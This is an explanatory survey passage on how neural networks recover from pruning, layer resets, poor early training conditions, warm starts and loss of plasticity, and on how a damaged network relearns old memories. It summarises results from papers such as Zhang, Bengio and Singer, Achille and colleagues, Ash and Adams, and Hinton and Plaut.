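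A model's performance just after pruning is a poor guide to its performance after retraining. *Small LLMs* (2026) measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. One model had a perplexity of 24,686 after losing half its weights, about as bad as guessing evenly among that many words. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, it was level with models pruned by other methods, many of which had been much less damaged before retraining. The comparison includes only pruned models, so it doesn't show that any of them caught up with the original.

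Models can recover almost fully from lighter pruning. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) applied a method called RestoreLCC to pruned versions of LLaMA-7B, including one with half its weights deleted individually and one with 20% removed by structured pruning. The recovered models came close to the original's 59.99% accuracy on commonsense questions.

Models need more retraining data to recover from heavier pruning. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) pruned models that take both images and text, then retrained them on different shares of a dataset. When pruning removed up to 45% of the language model's weights, retraining on 5% of the data gave more than 90% of the performance reached with the full dataset. At 60%, the gap between partial and full data was wider, and the paper concludes that models pruned by more than half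 need all the data.

Pruning more doesn't always leave a model worse after retraining. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) pruned and fine-tuned a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion weights, and the versions pruned by 10% and 15% outperformed the one pruned by 5%. This resembles the benefit of disruptive pruning that Bartoldson and colleagues found, but a reversal in one model could also be chance.

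Difficult abilities may not come back even after long retraining. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined a Llama 3.1 model that had lost half its layers and then been distilled on about 94 billion tokens. It answered 23.9% of the GSM8K mathematics problems correctly, about half the original model's score, and scored 15.3% on the MBPP+ programming tasks, about a third of the original's. The paper calls this suggestive evidence, because the model differs from those in its controlled experiments in how much its developers pruned, which layers they chose and what data they used. More distillation, better data or later training stages might close part of the gap. After distilling Nemotron Nano 2, NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning, preference tuning and model merging, so the final model's abilities don't come from recovery alone.

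## Resetting single layers to their initial values

Engineers normally retrain a network after pruning to repair the damage. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer of a trained image classifier to its initial values and measured how well the network still worked without retraining.

### Two ways to overwrite a layer

The procedure is short:

1. Train a network, saving its weights before the first step and after every epoch.
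2. In the finished network, overwrite the weights of one layer. Re-initialization puts back the random values that this layer had before training. Re-randomization draws new random values from the same distribution.
3. Leave every other layer at its trained values and measure the error on test images.

A layer is critical if resetting it raises the error sharply, and robust if the error hardly changes. Zhang, Bengio and Singer used "ambient" instead of "robust" in the 2019 text and changed the term in the journal version (2022). They set no numerical threshold, because the two kinds of layer were easy to tell apart.

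Because the network isn't trained after the reset, the test measures how well it tolerates damage rather than how well it recovers. A network whose accuracy falls to chance might relearn the layer within an epoch, and one that keeps its accuracy has no lost accuracy to regain.

A network with two weights shows why resetting a layer to its initial value and redrawing it at random can give different results. The network computes $v w x$, the correct output is $3x$, and training starts at $w = 10$ and $v = 0.1$. Gradient descent with small steps ends near $w = 10.004$ and $v = 0.3$, because the loss is much steeper in $v$ than in $w$. Putting $w$ back to 10 leaves the output at about $2.999x$, so $w$ is robust to re-initialization. Putting $v$ back to 0.1 gives about $1.0x$, so $v$ is critical. If a new random draw sets $w$ to −6, the output becomes about $-1.8x$, because the trained $v$ gives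 the correct output only when $w$ is close to its value during training.

### Which layers are critical

Zhang and colleagues first tested a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST. Setting any one layer to new random values reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to its initial values did serious damage only in the first layer. Widening the network made the upper layers more robust on average. The same happened on CIFAR-10, though less strongly. They take this as evidence that a large network trained on an easy task ends up with only a few critical layers.

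VGG networks on CIFAR-10 had more critical layers, again near the input. In ResNets, which consist mostly of residual blocks that add their result to their input to compute $x + f(x)$, critical blocks turned up throughout the network. The blocks form stages, and the first block of each stage changes the size of the image representation, so it can't simply pass its input on. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating each stage as a small network with its own sensitive start.

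Residual blocks that were robust to re-initialization were also robust to re-randomization, unlike the ResNets' final classification layer. This is probably because $x$ is much larger than $f(x)$ in these blocks, so randomizing $f$ barely changes the block's output, $x + f(x)$. On ImageNet, which is harder, many of these blocks became critical, particularly in smaller ResNets such as ResNet-18.

The table gives test error in percent. For the reset, Zhang and colleagues overwrote one residual block at a time and averaged the results.

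| Network | Full network | One block reset | Blocks frozen before training | Blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

The averages overstate the networks' robustness because they leave out the first block of each stage, where a reset is most likely to hurt performance. The effect also varies widely between blocks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation across blocks is 5.36 points, larger than the average rise of 3.8 points.

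These networks also performed worse than they could have, because Zhang and colleagues trained them without weight decay or batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, to avoid other influences on the weights. With both, ResNet-50 reached about 25% error on ImageNet instead of 35%. The split between robust and critical layers was still clear, but, oddly, resetting a layer to its values after the first epoch now often did more harm than resetting it to its values before training. This may be because, on CIFAR-10, some of these layers were further from their starting values after one epoch than at the end of training. On ImageNet the link was unclear.

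### Resetting several layers at once

Layers that are robust when reset one at a time are generally not robust when reset together. In a network with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, every layer above the first was robust individually, but the network failed when all of them were reset at once. Resetting two of every three layers was only slightly better, while resetting alternate layers left the error low. The deeper ResNets gave the same result on CIFAR-10. ResNet-152 failed when Zhang and colleagues reset all its robust blocks, but by choosing the blocks better they could reset about half of them without the network failing.

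The last two columns of the table come from a different experiment. Zhang and colleagues either froze the same blocks at their random starting values before training or removed them, then trained the rest. With the blocks frozen, ResNet-152 reached 9.17% error on CIFAR-10, close to the full network's 8.54% and far lower than the error after resetting the same blocks together in the finished network. The other layers can adapt to random blocks if those blocks stay fixed from the start of training.

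Removing the blocks gave 9.23% on CIFAR-10 for all three ResNet depths, since they become the same network when one block is left per stage. So the frozen blocks contributed almost nothing on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, removing the blocks from ResNet-152 was much worse than freezing them, so the random blocks were useful there.

### Distance from the starting values

Zhang and colleagues found that how far training moved a layer's weights did not reliably indicate whether the layer was critical. They measured both the typical change per weight and the largest change in any single weight. In the small MNIST network, neither was clearly related to which layers were critical. In VGG-16, the typical change was smaller in the robust upper layers, but the largest single change was large in some of them. In ResNet-50, the relation was weak.

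A layer that has barely moved from its initial values will be robust to resetting, and the journal version reports that many robust layers hardly changed during training. But a layer can also move a long way and stay robust if it moves in directions that barely affect the loss.

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, repeated the resets on ResNet-18, one convolutional layer at a time instead of a whole block. Most layers were robust and a few were critical, and this held when they changed the optimizer or the initialization method. They also tried to tell the layers apart from their weights alone, using two more measures: the spectral norm of the change in a layer's weights and the singular values of the weights themselves. Neither separated critical layers from robust ones.

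Their own measure, module criticality, uses the loss surface between a layer's starting values $\theta_i^0$ and its final values $\theta_i^F$. They move the layer part of the way back while keeping the others at their trained values, and add random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its weights:

$$\theta_i = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_i^0 + \alpha\,\theta_i^F + \text{noise}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the layer has its trained values and at $\alpha = 0$ its starting values. The criticality of layer $i$ is then

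$$\mu_i = \min_{\alpha,\,\sigma}\ \frac{\alpha^2\,\|\theta_i^F-\theta_i^0\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ lie between 0 and 1, and the minimum covers only those pairs at which the average training error stays below a chosen limit. A layer scores low if it can go most of the way back to its starting values (small $\alpha$) along a wide valley (large $\sigma$). Suppose that two layers have both moved a distance of 10:

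| | $\alpha$ | $\sigma$ | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.1 | 0.5 | $0.01 \times 100 / 0.25 = 4$ |
| Layer B | 0.8 | 0.1 | $0.64 \times 100 / 0.01 = 6{,}400$ |

Distance alone can't separate these layers.

The sum of all the layers' criticalities is a score for the whole network. Chatterji and colleagues prove that a lower score gives a tighter bound on the gap between training and test error. The intuition is that a layer that works just as well close to its random starting values holds little information about the particular training examples. The theorem covers a noisy version of the network with its layers moved part of the way back to those values. Applying it to the trained network requires the unproven assumption that the noise and the partial reset never improve the test error.

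They tested the score on nine architectures trained on CIFAR-10. It ranked 28 of the 36 pairs correctly by generalization error, more than any of the older measures they compared it with. Eight errors are a lot for a theory of why some architectures generalize better, and one of them placed ResNet-101 behind VGG-16. The measure does, however, capture something about single layers that distance does not.

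### What robust layers imply for the target set

When Chatterji and colleagues moved a layer of ResNet-18 in a straight line from its trained values to its initial values, the error rose steadily, so if it is low at the end of the line, it is low all along it. A network with one robust layer reset is therefore in the same region as the trained network by the straight-line test. Its internal features, compared using CKA, also stayed similar to the trained network's.

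So the target set of training extends a long way along the weights of robust layers. Many endpoints work about equally well, and training doesn't need to give these layers any particular values. In the two-weight example, a run that starts from $w = -6$ instead of 10 ends near $w = -6.02$ and $v = -0.5$, where its output is again $3x$. The same happened on a larger scale in the frozen ResNets, where training found an endpoint whatever random values the frozen blocks had.

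The robust layers cannot vary independently, because resetting all of them together fails. How freely they can vary also depends on the task, since on ImageNet the frozen ResNet-152 was four points worse than the full one.

A normal final loss is not enough to show that a network recovered from noise added to a robust layer in the middle of a run, because the loss may never have risen.

### Other networks and adversarial images

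*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) applied layer re-initialization, among other tools, to networks that control simulated robot arms. Some of the networks trained on scenes whose colours and textures changed at random, a common way to prepare a robot for the real world. Dai and colleagues concluded that this training requires the internal layers to learn more. This fits the pattern in image classifiers, where fewer layers were robust to re-initialization when the task was harder.

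Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, applied the test to adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them. They first reproduced the results of Zhang and colleagues on ordinary images with a ResNet-50. Resetting layers near the input tended to make a normally trained network more resistant to attack, and no reset made it much less resistant. They infer that the weakness develops during training, in the layers that detect simple features. In a network trained on adversarial images, the early layers were very sensitive to resets, so this kind of training had changed them substantially. In their main experiments, unlike these, they retrained the layers after resetting them, so those results do not measure damage tolerance.

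Zhang and colleagues had tried to use robustness to re-randomization as a defence. Each time a small ResNet classified an image, the program replaced one randomly chosen block with one of four stored random versions. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.1% to 89.5%, while accuracy under a weak attack rose from 12.8% to 69.9%. Under a strong attack, accuracy rose only from 0.3% to 6.7%, and they warn that an attacker who allows for the randomness might defeat the defence completely.

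### Removing layers from language models

In language models, researchers usually skip a layer or set its weights to zero instead of restoring its random initial values. A transformer adds each block's output to the residual stream, so if a block is skipped, its input passes unchanged to the next one. Except where noted, the models below were not retrained after layers were removed.

Most layers can be removed one at a time without much harm to a model's predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first hardly raised perplexity. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Models with more layers lost less accuracy. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*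 (2026) removed 31 layers of LLaMA-2-7B one at a time, and perplexity rose by less than 0.5 for 21 of them.

However, the choice of layers to remove depends heavily on the criterion. The same paper used two rules that each picked eight layers from that model, with no overlap. One rule chose deep layers and the other chose layers nearer the middle. Removing the deep layers seemed to better preserve the model's performance on specific tasks, while removing the middle ones seemed to better preserve its general fluency.

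Perplexity can also miss the loss of a particular skill. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, zeroed one layer at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and tested the models on mathematics problems. Zeroing layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, cut accuracy by 60% to 80%, although Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23. On trivia questions, the worst drops were only 10% to 30%. The same layers were critical in versions of the models trained with instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning. A layer can therefore be robust for one task and critical for another, and the target set shrinks with each further ability an experimenter wants the model to keep.

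*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the closest language-model counterpart of re-initialization. It resets the layers of a fine-tuned model to their values before fine-tuning, and counts a layer as critical if the test loss rises significantly. Layers ranked similarly whichever dataset the model had been fine-tuned on. The values before fine-tuning already contain everything the model learned in pre-training, so a robust layer here is only one that fine-tuning didn't need to change.

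Losing several layers at once seems to harm language models as much as image classifiers, but the direct evidence is weak. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, replaced each layer of SmolLM2-135M with the average of its neighbours and found ten that the model could do without. Zeroing nine of these layers together raised perplexity from 22.6 to about 15.5 million. The collapse may come partly from zeroing the layers rather than replacing them with averages, and he measured perplexity on only ten sentences.

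He also added noise to one layer at a time and then trained only that layer for 200 steps. Noise in layer 11 raised perplexity to 4,323, and it was still 176 after training. Noise in layer 23, 24 or 27 raised perplexity to about 27, and training lowered it to about 20. That is below its value before the noise, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was recovery.

Which layers are critical could also change during training. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, tested this at five points in the pre-training of several open models. They skipped one block at a time and counted how often the model's most likely next word or word fragment changed. For OLMo-2 7B on general text, it changed at 13% to 15% of positions on average, so even a block the model can do without affects some individual predictions.

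The ranking of the blocks by this measure was fairly stable, with a typical rank correlation of 0.91 between neighbouring checkpoints and 0.68 between the first and the last (1 would mean an identical order). The sizes of the effects changed much more. Typically, a fifth of the blocks accounted for about two-thirds of the total change between the first and last checkpoints, and these were largely the same blocks for general text, mathematics and code.

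In six training runs of Pythia-160M, skipping a block changed 29% of the predictions early in training and 37% at the end. Tao and colleagues found that the size of each block's contribution relative to the residual stream also rose, from 0.39 to 0.59, so skipping a block removed more at the end. When they scaled the missing contributions to the same relative size at both points, the output changed slightly less at the end of training. The rise from 29% to 37% therefore doesn't show that the model had become more fragile. This result depended on the strength of the perturbation, and OLMo-2 7B showed a different balance between the size of the contributions and sensitivity to losing them, so the pattern may not hold for larger models.

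## Early training conditions that later training does not undo

Training can also go wrong without any damage to the weights, if the first epochs use poor data or leave out part of the training method. After normal conditions return, the training loss can fall as usual while accuracy on new images stays lower.

### Blurred images

The idea of a critical period comes from biology. Kittens that can't see with one eye during an early window of life may never see normally with it, while the same deprivation later does little harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether artificial networks also have such periods.

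They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. For the first $t_0$ epochs, they shrank every image from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained on the original images for 160 epochs, long enough for the networks to converge. Every network therefore trained on sharp images for the same number of epochs, and those that started with more blurred epochs trained for longer in total.

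Blur that lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs severely reduced final accuracy, raising the error to as much as three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. Final accuracy fell smoothly as the blur lasted longer. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, in the middle of the phase when accuracy normally rises fastest, and had little or no effect when it began much later.

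This window seems longer than the one in which SGD noise determines where a run ends. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 became stable to that noise within the first few epochs, although Achille and colleagues used a different network. Even after ordinary noise can no longer change the region where a run ends, bad data may still harm the run because it changes the loss surface.

Other temporary changes to the data had different effects:

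| Change during the early epochs | After normal data returned |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | Lasting loss of accuracy |
| Random noise in place of the images | Lasting loss, but smaller |
| Images upside down | Quick return to normal accuracy |
| Class labels swapped around | Quick return to normal accuracy |

Early training on noise does less harm than early training on blurred images, even though blurred images contain some information. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about images from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred images that images have no fine detail. Upside-down images have the same edges and textures as normal ones, so a network trained on them first only has to change how it combines these features.

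A shrinking step size could have produced the same result. It started at 0.05 and fell by 3% per epoch, to about 16% of its starting value by epoch 60. If the schedule kept running during the blur, a network that first saw sharp images at epoch 60 had to learn from them in much smaller steps. Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant step size and still found a critical period, on a longer time scale. They also found one in a ResNet-18, with Adam, and in a fully connected network trained on MNIST. Deeper networks lost more accuracy, and stronger weight decay made the period longer and less sharp.

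### The explanation from Fisher information

Achille and colleagues explain the critical period with Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's output probabilities react to small changes in its weights. They add it up over all the weights:

$$\operatorname{tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\big[\|\nabla_w\log p_w(y|x)\|^2\big]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $p_w(y|x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $y$. The classes in the average come from the network's own predictions, not from the true labels. A weight with low Fisher information can change or go to zero with little effect on the output.

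Over a normal run, this total rose quickly at first and then fell, while accuracy kept improving slowly. Sensitivity to a 40-epoch blur followed nearly the same curve. The proposed explanation is as follows:

1. While Fisher information is rising, the network forms its strong connections. With sharp images, most of them are in the middle layers.
2. Blur destroys the small and medium-sized patterns that the middle layers would detect, so the network relies on its top layers instead.
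3. If sharp images arrive early, Fisher information moves back to the middle layers.
4. After the total has fallen, each layer's share stays nearly constant. The middle layers remain underdeveloped however long training continues.

Achille and colleagues call the ability to move information between layers "information plasticity". As this account predicts, turning the images upside down did not change how information was divided among the layers.

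The evidence for the account is a correlation between two curves that peak at the same epochs. The experiments didn't change the Fisher information while keeping everything else the same. A fall in the total Fisher information is also ambiguous, because it can happen when a classifier becomes more confident, even if it loses no connections. Suppose a classifier has a single weight $w$ and gives one of two classes the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. Its Fisher information, $p(1-p)$, falls from 0.25 at $w=0$ to 0.018 at $w=4$.

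Because Fisher information approximates the curvature of the loss, Achille and colleagues suggest that a training run passes through a narrow, steep bottleneck early on and is then trapped in the valley beyond it. They reject the idea that blur sends the run to a single bad minimum, because the network would then escape either completely or not at all, and accuracy would not decline smoothly. The impaired networks did end in sharper minima, but Achille and colleagues think this may be a side effect and not the cause of the lower accuracy.

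### Switching off parts of self-supervised training

Bad early conditions can also come from the training method. DINO, a self-supervised method that learns from images without labels, trains a student network to match the outputs of a teacher network, whose weights are a slow running average of the student's. Centering and sharpening the teacher's outputs help prevent collapse, in which the network gives nearly the same output for every image.

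Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained a ResNet-18 with DINO on CIFAR-100 for two normal epochs, changed one part of the method for ten epochs, then restored it for eight. There were four versions of this experiment:

| Change for ten epochs | After eight normal epochs |
|---|---|
| No updates to the centering | No recovery |
| Teacher copies the student at every step | No recovery |
| No sharpening | Partial recovery |
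| Batches of 32 images instead of 256 | Partial recovery |

In the first two versions, the network's groupings of images still matched the true classes less well than before the change. In the other two, the ratio of the spread of images within classes to the spread between classes was within about 30% of its normal value after about five epochs.

Yang puts these results in an appendix and draws no conclusions from them, because the paper is about a warning signal for failing runs, not recovery. Yang does suggest that the failed runs had crossed into a different basin, but didn't measure barriers, and eight epochs is short compared with the 160 that Achille and colleagues allowed. The number of runs is also unclear. Yang reports one seed per condition for the main experiment, yet writes that "some seeds slowly recover" and others seem permanently degraded.

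"Recovery" is hard to define for the small batches, because they may not have been harmful. A network that Yang trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 from the start reached about 70% on the same kind of grouping test, compared with 55% for the normal settings.

The training loss doesn't help settle such cases. While the teacher was copying the student, the loss swung between 6.93 and 0.16, compared with about 6.8 in the normal run. Two networks that give the same confident output for every image agree perfectly, so a collapsed run can have a very low loss and look like a recovery to an experimenter who checks only the loss.

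### The cost of a warm start

Early training data can have a lasting effect on a network even when nothing is wrong with the data. Companies often receive new data every day, and it would save time to continue training yesterday's network on the enlarged dataset, which is called a warm start, instead of starting again from random weights. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that warm-started networks are worse at classifying new images than networks trained from random weights.

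They trained a network to convergence on a random half of the training images, then continued training it on all of them. For comparison, they trained a second network on all the images from a new random initialization. The table gives percent accuracy on images neither network had trained on. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and the three-layer network is fully connected.

| Network, dataset and optimizer | Fresh start | Warm start |
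|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, SGD | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN, Adam | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Three-layer network, SVHN, Adam | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10, SGD | 40.5 | 39.6 |

In the illustration with ResNets on CIFAR-10, the warm-started network and the one trained from scratch both classified the training images perfectly. The warm-started network therefore recovered completely on the training data and fell short only on new images. Warm starting did almost no harm to logistic regression, which has a convex loss, much as a one-bit change did not affect Summers and Dinneen's linear classifier.

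Training for a few epochs on half the data was enough to cause damage. The damage was greater when the first round contained less data. It also grew when the images arrived in batches of 1,000 and Ash and Adams continued training after each batch.

They tried to remove the penalty by testing every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates across the two rounds. Some warm-started networks matched fresh ones, but took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with the weights from the first round, so they had probably caught up by forgetting what they had learned. Weight decay and two other ways to limit overfitting helped both kinds of network but did not close the gap between them.

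The result complicates the explanation of critical periods. Ash and Adams point out that both of their training rounds used images from the same distribution, so missing detail can't be the only reason early training leaves lasting damage. It is harder to explain why training first on half of the normal images did harm when training first on upside-down images did not. Memorization may be the reason. Achille and colleagues shifted and mirrored their images at random, which makes them harder to memorize, while Ash and Adams trained to convergence on a small, unvarying set.

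Ash and Adams also used no step-size schedule, and their accuracies on CIFAR-10 are far below the 90% or more that ordinary training reaches, so the warm-start penalty could be smaller in a well-tuned run. Warm starting often helped, however, when they trained a ResNet-18 on one dataset and continued on a small part of another. As they used more of the second dataset, a fresh start frequently became better.

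### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams found a simple remedy. Before each new round of training, they multiply every weight by a factor below 1 and add a little random noise:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_i + p_i,\qquad p_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\quad 0<\lambda<1$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 without noise is a pure warm start, and setting it to 0 is a fresh one.

It seems to work because old and new images produce gradients of very different sizes. The network already classifies the old images with high confidence, so their gradients are tiny, while the new images it gets wrong have large ones. The new images then determine the weight updates almost entirely.

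Shrinking the weights reduces a network's confidence without changing its answers, at least in simple networks. In a network with $L$ layers, the activation $\max(0,x)$ and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by $\lambda$ multiplies the output scores by $\lambda^L$, which is 0.216 for three layers and $\lambda=0.6$. With two classes, let the lead be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The gradient of the loss with respect to this lead has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

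| | Lead | $p$ | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old image, before shrinking | 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 |
| New image, before shrinking | −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Old image, after shrinking | 1.30 | 0.785 | 0.215 |
| New image, after shrinking | −0.43 | 0.394 | 0.606 |

Before shrinking, the new image has about 350 times the effect of the old one. After shrinking, it has less than three times the effect, and the network still gives the same answer to both images.

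Real networks have bias terms and normalization, but they also tolerate shrinking well. A ResNet lost accuracy only at extreme values of $\lambda$, and a simple fully connected network lost accuracy only when $\lambda$ was below about 0.6.

Balancing the gradients is not enough on its own. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking the weights also balances them, but it damages what the network has learned, lengthens training and doesn't fully close the gap. Shrinking only the last layer's weights didn't solve the problem either. Adding a small amount of noise after shrinking improved accuracy and shortened training, but Ash and Adams don't establish why.

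In the experiment with batches of 1,000 images, training with $\lambda=0.6$ was much faster than a fresh start and reached the same accuracy. Smaller values could beat a fresh start's accuracy, although they took longer than $\lambda=0.6$. When Ash and Adams trained on one dataset and continued on another, using $\lambda=0.3$ did at least as well as the better of the warm and fresh starts, so an engineer would not need to know in advance which start was better.

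Applying shrink-and-perturb at every training step would be much like using weight decay with added noise. But ordinary weight decay didn't remove the penalty, and shrink-and-perturb still helped networks that already had as much weight decay as they could tolerate.

### Resetting the later layers during training

Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) use a stronger disturbance in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. They train an image classifier, give its later layers new random weights, train it again, and repeat this several times. More training follows every reset, unlike in Zhang, Bengio and Singer's resets of finished networks.

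Tests of the method used small datasets, where networks easily overfit. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 in percent. The networks in the last two columns received the same amount of training, ten rounds on top of the standard one.

| Dataset | Standard training | Longer training | Longer training with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 51.02 | 66.89 | 70.87 |
| Birds | 58.92 | 70.50 | 72.47 |
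| Aircraft | 57.16 | 65.29 | 70.82 |
| Indoor scenes | 56.04 | 61.29 | 64.40 |
| Dogs | 63.64 | 66.19 | 68.51 |

Longer training accounts for much of the improvement, so the comparison with the third column matters most. An earlier method, which resets a random subset of the weights, beat standard training but did worse than ordinary training of the same length. After the first round or so, its resets barely lowered the training accuracy, so the network had little to relearn.

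The effect of resetting weights depends heavily on which layers are reset. On the flower dataset, the standard method resets the last part of the network, about 75% of the weights. Resetting the early layers instead gave worse results than longer training without resets, even though it affected at most 25% of the weights.

Resetting the later layers seems to improve accuracy because the early layers have to work with different later layers each time, and so learn features that remain useful under varying conditions. Zhou and colleagues gave some later layers new random values in each round and froze them, and accuracy still rose significantly. When they used the same frozen values every time, the result was much worse. The gain does not seem to come from the later layers starting again on top of well-developed early layers, because the resets no longer helped significantly when they froze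 the early layers after the first round.

Resets may also remove what a network has memorized. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST images, a tenth of which had random labels, and repeatedly perturbed copies of it. Even when the network fit all its training labels, perturbation lowered accuracy much more on the mislabelled images. The network has to memorize these images one by one, and this knowledge appears to be more easily lost.

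Resets significantly improved accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an overly mild reset may let the network return to the same basin, while an overly strong one destroys the progress from earlier rounds. The accuracies are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show which basin the network ended in.

### Resets in reinforcement learning

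In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. It collects its own data, so early mistakes can affect the data it collects later. Many agents store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, so the first experiences can influence the network many times.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a tendency to overfit to early experience at the expense of later learning, and proposes periodically resetting layers of the network. The only settings are how often to reset and how many layers to reset. Resetting the whole network worked well for Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm whose networks typically have three layers.

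Resetting the whole network deletes everything stored in its weights, but the new network can still learn from the experiences in the buffer. Resets improved results on a wide range of tasks, with different kinds of input and networks of different depths. They overcame the bias, but weight decay and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not. Similarly, limiting overfitting in the warm-start experiments was no substitute for changing the weights between rounds.

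### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains on one task after another may eventually become bad at learning new ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, as distinct from forgetting, in which the network loses its old abilities. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested for it on tasks made from ImageNet and on reinforcement learning, using many variations of the network and the learning algorithm. With standard methods, the networks gradually got worse at learning until they did no better than a shallow network, one with very few layers.

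When a network learns a sequence of tasks, it starts each one from the weights that the previous one left. After enough tasks, training from those weights no longer succeeds, although the same procedure would work from new random weights. Ordinary training causes this, without any fault or deliberate damage. This is a problem for the claim that training reaches its target from many starting points.

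*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) studies sequences of thousands of ImageNet tasks and proposes a method called continual backpropagation. With every training example, the method reinitializes a small fraction of the least useful neurons. This should hardly affect the output, because these neurons contribute little to it. The method kept the networks able to learn in the supervised tests and in one preliminary reinforcement learning experiment.

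Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, replace sudden resets with a constant gentle pull. Their method, L2 Init, adds a penalty to the loss for moving away from the random starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \rho\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

Each step then moves every weight back toward its starting value by a fraction $2\eta\rho$ of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 0.001, a weight that has no effect on the current loss covers half the distance in about 690 steps. A weight that the current task needs stays away from its starting value, because the gradient of the loss opposes the pull.

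Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights all reach zero, its gradients are also zero, so it can't start learning again. L2 Init avoids this by pulling the weights towards their random starting values. In tests with several kinds of changing data, L2 Init reduced the loss of plasticity more consistently than the earlier methods that Kumar and colleagues compared it with.

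## Relearning abilities that were damaged or removed

A network can lose an ability because of damage to its weights, later training on other data, or a deliberate attempt to remove it. Relearning the ability may take much less training than learning it the first time.

Psychologists who study memory call this gain in speed savings. If a network needs $N_1$ training steps to reach a certain accuracy the first time and $N_2$ steps to reach it again after the loss, then

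$$\text{savings} = \frac{N_1 - N_2}{N_1}$$

A network that takes 1,000 steps to learn a task and 200 to relearn it has savings of 0.8. Unlike iteration cost, savings compare relearning with learning the task for the first time.

Fast relearning alone is weak evidence that a trace of the ability survived in the weights. The network may also relearn quickly because the task is easy, its general features are good, or retraining uses larger steps than the original training. A stronger test is to retrain the network on only some of what it lost and check whether the rest also returns.

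### Retraining on a few items restores others

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, ran this test on a small network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. They credit Hinton and Sejnowski with first describing the effect, a year earlier. The experiment had three stages:

1. They taught the network 100 pairs of random ten-digit binary strings, so that it produced the second string of a pair when given the first. After 1,300 passes through the list, it knew them perfectly.
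2. They trained it on five new random pairs for 400 passes without repeating the old ones, which damaged its memory of them.
3. They retrained it on some of the original 100 pairs and measured the error on all of them.

Early in retraining, the pairs left out of the retraining set improved nearly as much as the pairs in it, even when the set contained only 10 of the 100 pairs. Because the pairs were random, those 10 contained no information about the other 90, so the improvement in the other 90 must have come from information still in the weights.

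In Hinton and Plaut's explanation, the network stores each pair across many connections, and every connection helps to store many pairs. Retraining on some pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values, which also helps the network recall the other pairs.

Hinton and Plaut's experiment doesn't measure savings in training time. The plots cover 20 passes of retraining, compared with 1,300 passes of original training, but the original training continued until the network was perfect. A fair comparison would count the passes needed to reach the same error in original training and in retraining.

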